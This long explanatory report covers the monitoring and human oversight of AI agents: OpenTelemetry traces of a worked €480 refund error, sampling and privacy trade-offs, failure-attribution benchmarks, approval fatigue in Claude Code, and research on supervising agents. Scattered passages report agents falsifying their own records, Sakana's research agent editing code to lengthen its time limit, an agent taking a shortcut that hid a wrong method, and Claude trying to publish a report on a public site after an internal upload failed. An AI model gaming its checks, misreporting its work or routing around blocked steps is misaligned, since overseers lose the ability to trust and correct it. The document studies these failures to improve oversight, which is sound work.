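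Products also depart from the conventions in ways that are hard to notice. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compared more than a dozen. Some replaced the standard names with private ones before the data reached the dashboard. A mismatch in names makes a dashboard show a zero and no error message. One product sent every number as text, so dashboards had to convert token counts before adding them up. Another attached tool calls to the agent's span instead of giving each call its own, so the time each tool ran was lost. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with some of the products he ranks low, and he jokingly calls the ranking his personal one. His advice, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is to look at the raw spans and check them automatically against the official conventions with Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for this.

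### A refund of €480 instead of €120

A customer buys four chairs at €120 each, €480 in total. One arrives with a broken leg, so the shop owes her €120. A planning agent receives her message, asks a claims agent to check the claim and then asks a payments agent to pay her. The table gives times in seconds after 14:02:00. Its last column draws on message contents that the shop has chosen to record.

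| Span | Parent | Operation | Start–end | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent planner | 0.0–22.0 | The whole run |
| 2 | 1 | chat | 0.1–2.4 | The planner decides to have the claim checked |
| 3 | 1 | invoke_agent claims | 2.5–10.9 | Hand-over to the claims agent |
| 4 | 3 | chat | 2.6–4.8 | The claims agent chooses which records to fetch |
| 5 | 3 | execute_tool get_order | 4.9–5.3 | The database returns "4 chairs, amount 480" |
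| 6 | 3 | execute_tool get_photos | 5.4–7.1 | The tool returns a photo of one broken chair |
| 7 | 3 | chat | 7.2–10.8 | The claims agent answers "Valid. One chair damaged. Amount: €480" |
| 8 | 1 | chat | 11.0–13.2 | The planner writes "Refund €480" |
| 9 | 1 | invoke_agent payments | 13.3–19.6 | Hand-over to the payments agent |
| 10 | 9 | chat | 13.4–15.6 | The payments agent prepares the refund |
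| 11 | 9 | execute_tool issue_refund | 15.7–16.9 | The payment provider accepts €480 |
| 12 | 9 | chat | 17.0–19.5 | The payments agent reports success |
| 13 | 1 | chat | 19.7–21.9 | The planner tells the customer the money is on its way |

The claims agent copied "amount" from the order database, where it means the value of the order. The planner treated it as the sum owed. This is the same kind of misunderstanding as with "moved" in the database example, except that here both readers are machines. All thirteen spans end without an error, so a dashboard that colours runs by status shows this run in green.

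The refund call starts 4.9 seconds after the claims agent's answer, which is too soon for a person to step in. It may also be too soon for an automatic monitor that works from the trace. OpenTelemetry's software sends a span only after it has ended, and by default it may hold finished spans for up to five seconds to send them in batches. Span 7 ends at 10.8 seconds and could leave the shop's server as late as 15.8 seconds, a tenth of a second after the refund call begins. A check meant to prevent the payment therefore has to run inside the refund tool, where it can compare the sum requested with the price of the damaged goods before any money moves.

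### What the developer, the operator and the overseer each read

Suppose a new version of the claims agent goes live at noon, and the payment provider sends each day's refunds to the banks at 18:00. Customers who receive too much seldom complain. At 15:10 the operator notices on a graph that the average refund has doubled since noon, which leaves 2 hours 50 minutes to cancel any incorrect refunds.

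The operator next searches across many traces to find out how far the problem extends. Each span for an agent's work may include the agent's version, so the operator looks for runs since noon that used the new version and called the refund tool. The operator finds 60 in which the shop refunded a whole order for partial damage, and can see from token counts and response times that the models themselves are running normally.

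The developer wants to know how €120 became €480. She opens spans 5, 7 and 8 of a trace and reads the messages in order. She needs the exact text, the model and the agent's version to reproduce the mistake and test a fix. Most of this can wait until the next day.

The overseer has to decide whether to suspend refunds and whether to cancel those already issued. Instead of thirteen spans, she needs a few lines: the payments agent has overpaid 60 customers since noon, those refunds can all still be cancelled until 18:00, the agent is still running, and the operator has known since 15:10. Hardly any of this information comes from standard attributes.

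### Facts that designers have to add

| What the overseer needs to know | What a standard trace holds | What the shop could add |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do at the moment | The agent's name and version | "May refund up to €500 without approval", and who set the limit |
| Whether the action can be undone | Nothing | "Cancellable until 18:00", with the command that cancels it |
| What happened in the outside system | The tool call ended without an error | The provider's own entry: "€480 pending" |
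| Who has been told | Nothing | Who received the alert, when, and who accepted responsibility for it |

CNCF's *Telemetry that matters* (2026) recommends "zero-code" tools, which collect data without any change to an application's source code, for quick first installations and for software that a company can't alter. Such tools can time a call to a payment provider, but they can't identify €500 as the agent's limit or 18:00 as a deadline. Those are the shop's own rules, so someone has to write them in.

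The record should include the limit that applied when the agent acted, since somebody may change it the next day. OpenTelemetry added a feature to its specification in June 2026 that would make this easier. Datadog's newsletter describes it as a way to attach a fact once to a "context", and all telemetry from that context then carries it. Once the makers of the shop's software have adopted the feature, the shop could attach the agent's limit at the start of a run and find it on all thirteen spans.

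Reversibility is harder to handle this way because it changes after the span has closed. The refund in span 11 can be cancelled at 14:02 but not at 18:01, yet the span stays the same. The refund's status in the outside system also changes, from "pending" to "paid", as does the list of people who know about it. An overseer's display therefore has to look up these facts each time she opens it, using the refund's identifier from the trace. A program other than the agent should supply them, since agents sometimes falsify their own records, as METR found in the OpenAI case.

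*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) calls for a shared format that would record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. OpenTelemetry's draft already covers most of that list. The paper also reports that, among the tools agents use, the share that act by editing files, running code or moving money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. As that share grows, it matters more whether an action has taken effect and whether anyone can reverse it, but the paper's list includes neither.

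Sometimes no spans arrive at all. In a November post on missing telemetry, OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting. The shop can tell the two apart by comparing its traces with an independent count. If the payment provider lists 400 refunds for the day and the traces contain 310 refund calls, 90 refunds are missing from the traces.

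### Keeping everything or keeping a sample

The contents of a trace take far more space than its structure. A model generally receives the whole conversation at every call, so software that stores each call in full stores the early messages many times. If every call adds 2 kilobytes of new text, a run of *n* calls takes *n*(*n* + 1) kilobytes. Ten calls need 110 kilobytes, and 500 calls need about 250 megabytes. Storing only the new text would reduce the 500-call run to 1 megabyte, but a developer would then have to reassemble the input to each call.

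Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank which logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents would find the cost of keeping and processing the data impractical. One way out is to sample. A program that keeps 10% of runs at random cuts storage by nine tenths and still gives good estimates of averages, such as the usual length of a run. It is a poor way to catch rare events. Each bad run has a 90% chance of going unrecorded, so the chance of missing all of five bad runs is

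0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The shop would need 29 bad runs to have a 95% chance of keeping even one. And if a particular customer complains, the chance that a record of her case exists is one in ten.

A program can decide which runs to keep when they start or after they end. Head sampling decides at the start, which uses few resources but relies only on the information available by then. OpenTelemetry lists the facts that should be available when a span begins, including the operation, the provider and the model requested. Nobody could tell from these facts that a refund is going to be wrong. Tail sampling waits until the spans have come in and then applies rules, such as keeping every run that contains an error. That rule would discard the chair refund, which has no errors, but a rule that keeps every run containing a call to `issue_refund` would keep it. Tail sampling requires the program to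 hold the spans of every unfinished run, which is easy when runs last 22 seconds and much harder when agents work for eight hours.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the monitoring to the risk, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans is watched more closely than one summarising meeting notes. They take the idea from network security, where the NetFlow protocol might log one packet in a thousand. This comparison supports setting different levels of monitoring for different systems more than it supports random sampling, which can catch a burst of many packets but could miss a wrong refund made in a single call. Their other example, Anthropic's safety classifiers, fits agents better. Anthropic cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. The shop could similarly keep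 a basic record of every run and the full contents only of runs that move money.

### Privacy

The messages in the refund case include a customer's name and address and photographs of the inside of her home. OpenTelemetry warns that message contents are likely to contain personal information. An older edition of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, lists privacy and data size among the reasons users must be able to turn off the capture of prompts and replies.

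Switching off the recording of message contents protects the customer but leaves the developer with three spans that show normal durations but no text. A company can instead keep the contents in a more restricted store, using a separate event that the conventions define for carrying messages apart from the trace. The operator could then see that span 7 exists and how long it took, while only the developer investigating the fault could open its text. Software may also shorten or filter messages, but a filter that removes every sum of money as financial data would remove the one fact this investigation depends on.

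Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn on content capture, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. OpenTelemetry leaves these decisions to the company, although the law limits some of them.

### Where the trace stops

If the claims agent runs inside the shop's own software, the shop's trace includes the agent's four inner steps (spans 4 to 7). When an outside vendor runs it instead, the shop can record only its own side of the exchange, so the trace omits those steps and shows a call that lasted 8.4 seconds and returned "Amount: €480". The later edition of OpenTelemetry's conventions reflects this difference by using one kind of span for invoking an agent as a remote service and another for invoking one inside the same program.

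The vendor may well have recorded the missing spans, possibly under the same trace identifier if the shop sent it and the vendor's software accepted it. The shop can't read those spans without an agreement with the vendor. Under such an agreement, an engineer at the shop could give the vendor the identifier, and the vendor could find the run in minutes. If their records don't share an identifier, the two companies have to match times and amounts by hand. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records only through details such as a server's name.

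Sampling worsens the problem at a boundary. The `traceparent` line can include a mark that shows whether the sender is keeping the run, and a receiver that follows it will keep the same runs. If each company instead picks 10% of runs independently, both companies will keep their halves of only 1% of runs. A contract with an outside agent's vendor could require the vendor to follow the mark, keep its spans for a stated period and hand them over within a stated number of hours.

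### Finding the fault in a complete trace

Even a trace that records every span and message may not show which step was at fault. In the chair refund, the database used a vague label, the claims agent passed the figure on without saying what it was, the planner didn't ask, and the payments agent paid for four chairs when one was damaged. Correcting any one of these errors would have prevented the overpayment.

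*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies such cases. The researchers and other expert annotators read about 150 traces from multi-agent systems and derived MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The annotators applied the labels consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels, and the researchers used it to label more than 1,600 traces. Roughly 44% of the failures were in system design, such as agents repeating steps or failing to stop when they should. About 32% were misalignment between agents, such as one withholding information or failing to ask for it, and about 24% were missing or faulty checks of the result.

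The chair refund fits all three groups. A shop can use MAST to learn which kinds of failure are common in its system, and so where better instructions or an extra check would help, but MAST does not identify which step of a particular run the developer should repair.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, people marked the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made it. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify both by reading the entire log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it to locate the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.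 Models were better at identifying the agent when they read the whole log at once, but going step by step helped them find the exact step.

Under that definition, the decisive error in the chair refund is the claims agent's answer in span 7. The definition is consistent for scoring, but a developer might reasonably start by adding a check inside the refund tool, which would have caught this mistake and others that begin in different agents.

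TRAIL, a benchmark by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), is closer to daily engineering because its traces use OpenTelemetry's format. It contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software. Human annotators marked 841 errors in these traces, and the tested models had to identify each error's type and the span where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Many traces were very long, and some were longer than the tested models could take in.

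These scores come from models of early 2025. Later the same year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) reported 47% accuracy at naming the step on the computer-generated part of Who&When and 29% on the harder, hand-built part. Its method asks the model to propose a cause, imagine a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2025 figures are not an upper limit for today's models.

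More recent evidence comes from the Hugging Face and METR investigations of the July breach. Both relied on AI models to get through the records, though neither scored the models against known answers. The investigations suggest that current models can assemble a chronology from records that no person has time to read, but that people still have to check which event caused which.

Some difficulties will remain even with better models. CNCF's *The signal in the storm* (2025) warns that more telemetry can make engineers feel in control while they understand less of the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. If the claims agent had written "the refund due is the order total, as policy requires", a reader might look for a mistaken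 policy that had nothing to do with the error.

A trace records the order of events. The surest way to find out which of them mattered is to rerun the case with one thing changed. The developer replaces the real refund tool with an imitation that pays nobody, then restarts the run after span 7 with the answer changed to "Order value: €480. Refund due: €120". Because a model may answer differently each time, she runs this perhaps 20 times with the new wording and 20 times with the original. If the original leads to a €480 refund in 18 of 20 runs and the new wording in none, she has good evidence that the wording caused the wrong refund. For this test she needs the full messages, the agents' instructions and the same versions of the models. The shop will have most of these only if it asked for them before the refund went wrong.

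The overseer can act long before that work is done. To suspend refunds at 15:15, she needs to know that the shop is refunding the price of four chairs for one broken chair. A program can find every such case by comparing the refund with the price of the damaged goods, but the standard doesn't require the shop to record either number.

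## Developers and scientists supervising AI agents

A record of an agent's work helps only if someone reads it in time to act on it. Software developers now spend much of their week watching agents write and run code, and some scientists watch agents analyse their data. They are usually both operators and overseers, because they want the work finished and are also supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

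Much of the data on what these developers and scientists do comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and can observe how customers use it. Anthropic also profits when customers let the agent do more.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before each action. Users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

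Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise the agent. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong. But Anthropic also notes that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so some may have trusted it from the start.

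Users' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that they follow the work but aren't mainly looking for danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own.

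The agent also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Across all tasks, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to ask for approval before acting. These stops are useful but depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure. The claims agent in the chair refund would probably not have stopped, because it did not detect any ambiguity in the word "amount".

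People are less involved when agents do more complex work. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted a human as involved when there was none.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Anthropic made such a choice on 14 August 2026, when it began making automatic review the default for most individual and small-team customers.

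### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence of approval fatigue, in which people receive so many permission requests that they stop reading them closely. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The difference is stronger evidence than the approval rate alone, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users probably pay more attention to a plan because it arrives before the work starts and they can compare it with what they want. They have to work out the effects of a single command while in the middle of other work.

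To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an automatic check that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The published totals make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

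| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain why they missed five out of six dangerous commands early on. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't expect to find a dangerous one.

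The table also shows that human review after the classifier would have added little. If testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier let through and made the same decisions, they would have caught 6 of the remaining 116 and raised the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers protecting their own work might do better, since these testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

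A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks, so the classifier adds a check for those users. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

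Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to make decisions just when the agent is doing something unusual, possibly after a long stretch without being asked anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### One fly in place of the group

A dangerous command is visible in the request for approval, but *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an error that could not be seen in the result. Passi and Singh did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and study how the agents perform.

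In one task, the agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the margin that the scientists had set for a correct answer. At first, the scientists thought the run had succeeded.

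When they reviewed how the agent had reached the figures, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies. It had used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 4. An agent that uses only the fourth fly also gets 4, but with the fifth it would get 10. Even when using one fly gives the right average, it hides how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before drawing any conclusion from the average.

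Passi and Singh use cases like this to argue that effective oversight has four conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | In the fly task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Agents may take shortcuts that leave the answer plausible |
| Observation | A view of the steps and assumptions behind the result | How many flies went into the average |
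| Control | Ways to direct the agent and limit what it may do | A requirement to report an average for each fly |
| Timely intervention | The chance to stop, redirect or undo the work before an error spreads | A rerun before anyone uses the figure |

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but Passi and Singh find that builders tend to focus on intervention itself. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Someone who has a pause button but can't tell when to press it may become a "moral crumple zone", a term Passi and Singh borrow for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

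The agent must also be unable to change the controls placed on it. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested an agent for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

The fieldwork explains how a wrong method can escape notice, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It took place in a laboratory whose staff look for agents' failures as part of their research. Most users have less time to look, and many would have accepted the fly result.

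### Can oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They begin by noting that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than a person can review them. In an example from Passi and Singh, Magentic-One, a system of five agents, was asked which two cities, among the birthplaces of US presidents, are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a user half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

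People can't read everything, so they look for shortcuts. The stream of requests wears down their attention, and several biases add to the effect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with the agent's decision if they see it before forming their own.

A developer who no longer writes code also gradually loses the ability to judge it, and a beginner who starts with an agent may never acquire that ability. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases that require human intervention.

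Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, hasty approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making later agents harder to supervise.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Logs directly record how much agents produce, and Anthropic's experiment measured the decline in attention within a session. The loss of skill is so far mostly inferred from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. They also cite developers' own complaints about losing focus and understanding. To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people without an agent before and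 after a long period of using one.

Older experiments with automation support the worry about rare failures. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. As machines took over more of the work, people and machines together did better in routine operation, and the people's workload tended to fall. But situation awareness declined, and so did performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond helping people analyse information and began helping them choose an action. Coding agents go much further, since they choose actions and carry them out. However, the meta-analysis covers experiments on conventional automation, most of them short, so it is better evidence about losing track of a task than about losing a skill over years.

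Critics reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user must authorise a plan that is still unfolding. Anthropic's usage data gives the critics some support, since experienced users seem to develop their own way of supervising. But users can both adapt and tire, and the experiment supports Mitchell and colleagues because attention fell within a single session, too quickly for years of experience to be the remedy.

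### Displays that show plans, reasons and forecasts

If people can't read everything, designers have to decide what to show them. An influential proposal is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues developed for military work with unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency for Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets out three levels that correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. The display shows the agent's current actions and plans at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty, at the third.

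For the fly task, such a display might read:

- Action: "Averaging speed with light on and off. Flies used: 1."
- Reason: "This fly has the most complete labels."
- Forecast: "Result probably close to the group average. Uncertain, because it rests on one fly."

A biologist would object at the first line, but she would need the other two lines to decide whether to correct the agent or look into the missing labels.

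Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the idea in a simulation. Each participant acted as an operator and carried out missions by giving orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans and marked one as its first choice. Every participant used three versions of the display. The first gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its forecasts and their uncertainty.

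Participants completed eight missions with each version. In three of them, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it didn't account for outside information, such as a commander's intent, so participants had to judge when to follow or overrule it. Performance, trust and participants' ratings of the interface improved as the display showed more. Workload and response time did not increase.

That is encouraging, but the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions, which gave participants good reason to check its advice. The testers in Anthropic's experiment encountered only one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary ones. A display that helps people catch frequent mistakes may help less when mistakes are rare.

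Related experiments found that greater transparency improved some outcomes but not others. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose as the display showed more information, but stopped rising when uncertainty was added. This may be appropriate, since people should not trust an agent more than its performance warrants. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that showing uncertainty seemed to make an interface less usable, but operators performed better and relied more on the interface's key parts. A designer who relied only on users' ratings might have removed the feature that helped them.

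DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, has reviewed studies of transparency, considering performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload separately. This matters because a display can improve one of these while making another worse. More detail may help an operator choose the right plan but take so long to read that it is too late to use the plan. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the researchers who developed the model, and from tasks in which an agent proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. Supervising a coding agent can differ from these tasks because the agent may take hundreds of steps after its user accepts the plan.

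Language models also make it harder to show supervisors the real reasons for a recommendation. In a simulation, designers can make sure that the reasons on the screen are the ones behind the recommendation. They cannot be sure of this with a language model, because it writes its own explanation. The line "Flies used: 1" is more reliable if ordinary software counts the flies from the record of the run than if the agent reports the number.

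### Inspecting and redirecting language-model agents

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. Even experts relied too heavily on the agent when they worked slightly outside their own field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

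The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users examine them with some care, but this protects users only if the agent then does what the plan describes. Passi and Singh call the differences between what a user asks for, what the agent plans and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". In the fly task, the expected plan was sound, and the failure occurred during execution.

Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on any part of a result to see the steps and reasons behind it. A biologist who clicked on the average speed would find the single fly without reading the whole log. This design still needs testing. It would help most with results that people already doubt, but nobody doubted the first fly result.

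Users can also steer an agent before it starts. They can limit what it does, for instance by restricting the folders it may open or requiring approval before it deletes anything, and they can give it background, worked steps or a partial solution. The laboratory team argued about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained only the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent had to choose its own method and could choose badly. A maximal prompt spelled out steps and file formats, but one supervisor worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, while the maximal prompt used more tokens and so cost more.

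The same trade-off applies outside a test. A user who has to describe every step in advance may find it quicker to do the work herself, but the agent has to decide how to handle any step she leaves out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. Mitchell and colleagues criticise Anthropic's approach for relying on instructions at the start and on the agent to ask for help later. A user who hears nothing in between may have lost track of the work by the time the agent asks.

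### Agreeing with an agent and still losing control

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that achieving shared awareness is enough to keep a person and an agent coordinated. Research on teams generally assumes that members who compare their views and correct one another will come to agree, and that agreement will keep their work coordinated. But an agent can revise its plan while it works, its objectives may shift in response to feedback, and a software update or a new memory can change how it decides. The user may then be agreeing with a plan that the agent has abandoned.

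In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and the upload failed. Claude kept the goal of sharing the report but changed the plan, and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. If there had been no check and the screen had read "Sharing report: in progress", the user and Claude would have agreed about the goal and the state of the task, but the user would have had no say in who could read the report.

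Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling". People see coherent results and infer that they are in control, but they can't see that the agent has changed how it makes decisions. Repeated discussion may not help. If the agent's early output frames the problem badly, later exchanges can build on that framing, and the person and the agent may quickly agree on something wrong. A correction can also go out of date when the agent's priorities change.

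A defender of shared awareness could reply that the user and the agent never fully had it. The user expected the report to stay inside the company, while the agent was about to publish it, so their projections differed. Lou and colleagues partly accept this. They keep Endsley's three levels and propose measuring whether people and agents expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing aims. But even a perfect match may not last an hour, and someone has to decide when to check again. Their paper is a commentary that sets out research questions, so it doesn't establish how often agreement and control occur without each other in practice.

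Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems in Military Command and Control*, point out that test findings can also become outdated. An agent that keeps memories from earlier work may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. When agents delegate to one another, failures have consequences sooner, so an operator with an outdated idea of the system has less time to correct it. Richard and colleagues recommend stating in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A user's knowledge of an agent could have an expiry date too, such as the next update to the agent's model.

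### Pauses, selective displays, rotation and practice

Lou and colleagues propose that an agent must pause and get a person's renewed permission before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or hands work to an outside tool or system. The failed upload would have triggered a pause because a public website lay outside the original task. Passi and Singh also favour deliberate friction, with points where users can inspect or stop the work before a small error grows.

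Too many pauses can bring back approval fatigue. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that paused only before those would ask about 8 times in 1,000 actions. That leaves a user more time for each decision, but a program has to identify which actions are irreversible. Reversible actions can also cause trouble, as in the fly task, where a rerun could fix everything the agent did.

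What the user sees when the agent pauses matters as much as how often it pauses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, which guards against anchoring. They also suggest asking her a direct question, such as "What evidence would change your mind?" The agent could present a finished piece of work as one set of changes, so that she can judge related actions together.

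Selective displays can also reduce how much a supervisor has to read. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory used one when an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he could see that something was wrong with the data without reading the agent's log.

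The plot can also miss indexing errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one frame. The two lines still alternate and the graph looks normal, but each label is attached to the wrong frame. A separate test with a few hand-labelled frames could catch this if someone has anticipated the error. Because a selective display saves attention by leaving things out, its designer has to know what is safe to omit.

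Rotation and breaks address fatigue more directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, sharing long shifts and enforcing rest. Judging by Anthropic's figures, if rotation kept reviewers as alert as the testers were early in their sessions, they would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, but would still miss most of them. Each change of reviewer also takes time, because the new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing.

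Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without AI so that they keep their skills. A developer might fix some faults by hand, and a biologist might analyse one video herself. The researchers also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice, as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or retrain. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which gives people a reason to keep looking. But employers could use the results to judge staff, and workers who expect punishment may learn to spot the planted errors and neglect the rest.

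Supervision fails if reviewers lack time or authority. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so careful review would take a substantial part of their working time. Passi and Singh want employers to count review as part of the job and to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Most developers fill both roles, and if a project is due that evening, refusing a command means finishing late.

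## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: many vehicles, few helpers

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That number of assistants is usually enough because the cars seldom need help. But on 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. So many cars requested help at dark traffic lights that the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a reply.

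The assistants do not drive the cars. According to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*, they can suggest a lane or a path, which the car's software then acts on. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage began.

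### From noon to 20:24

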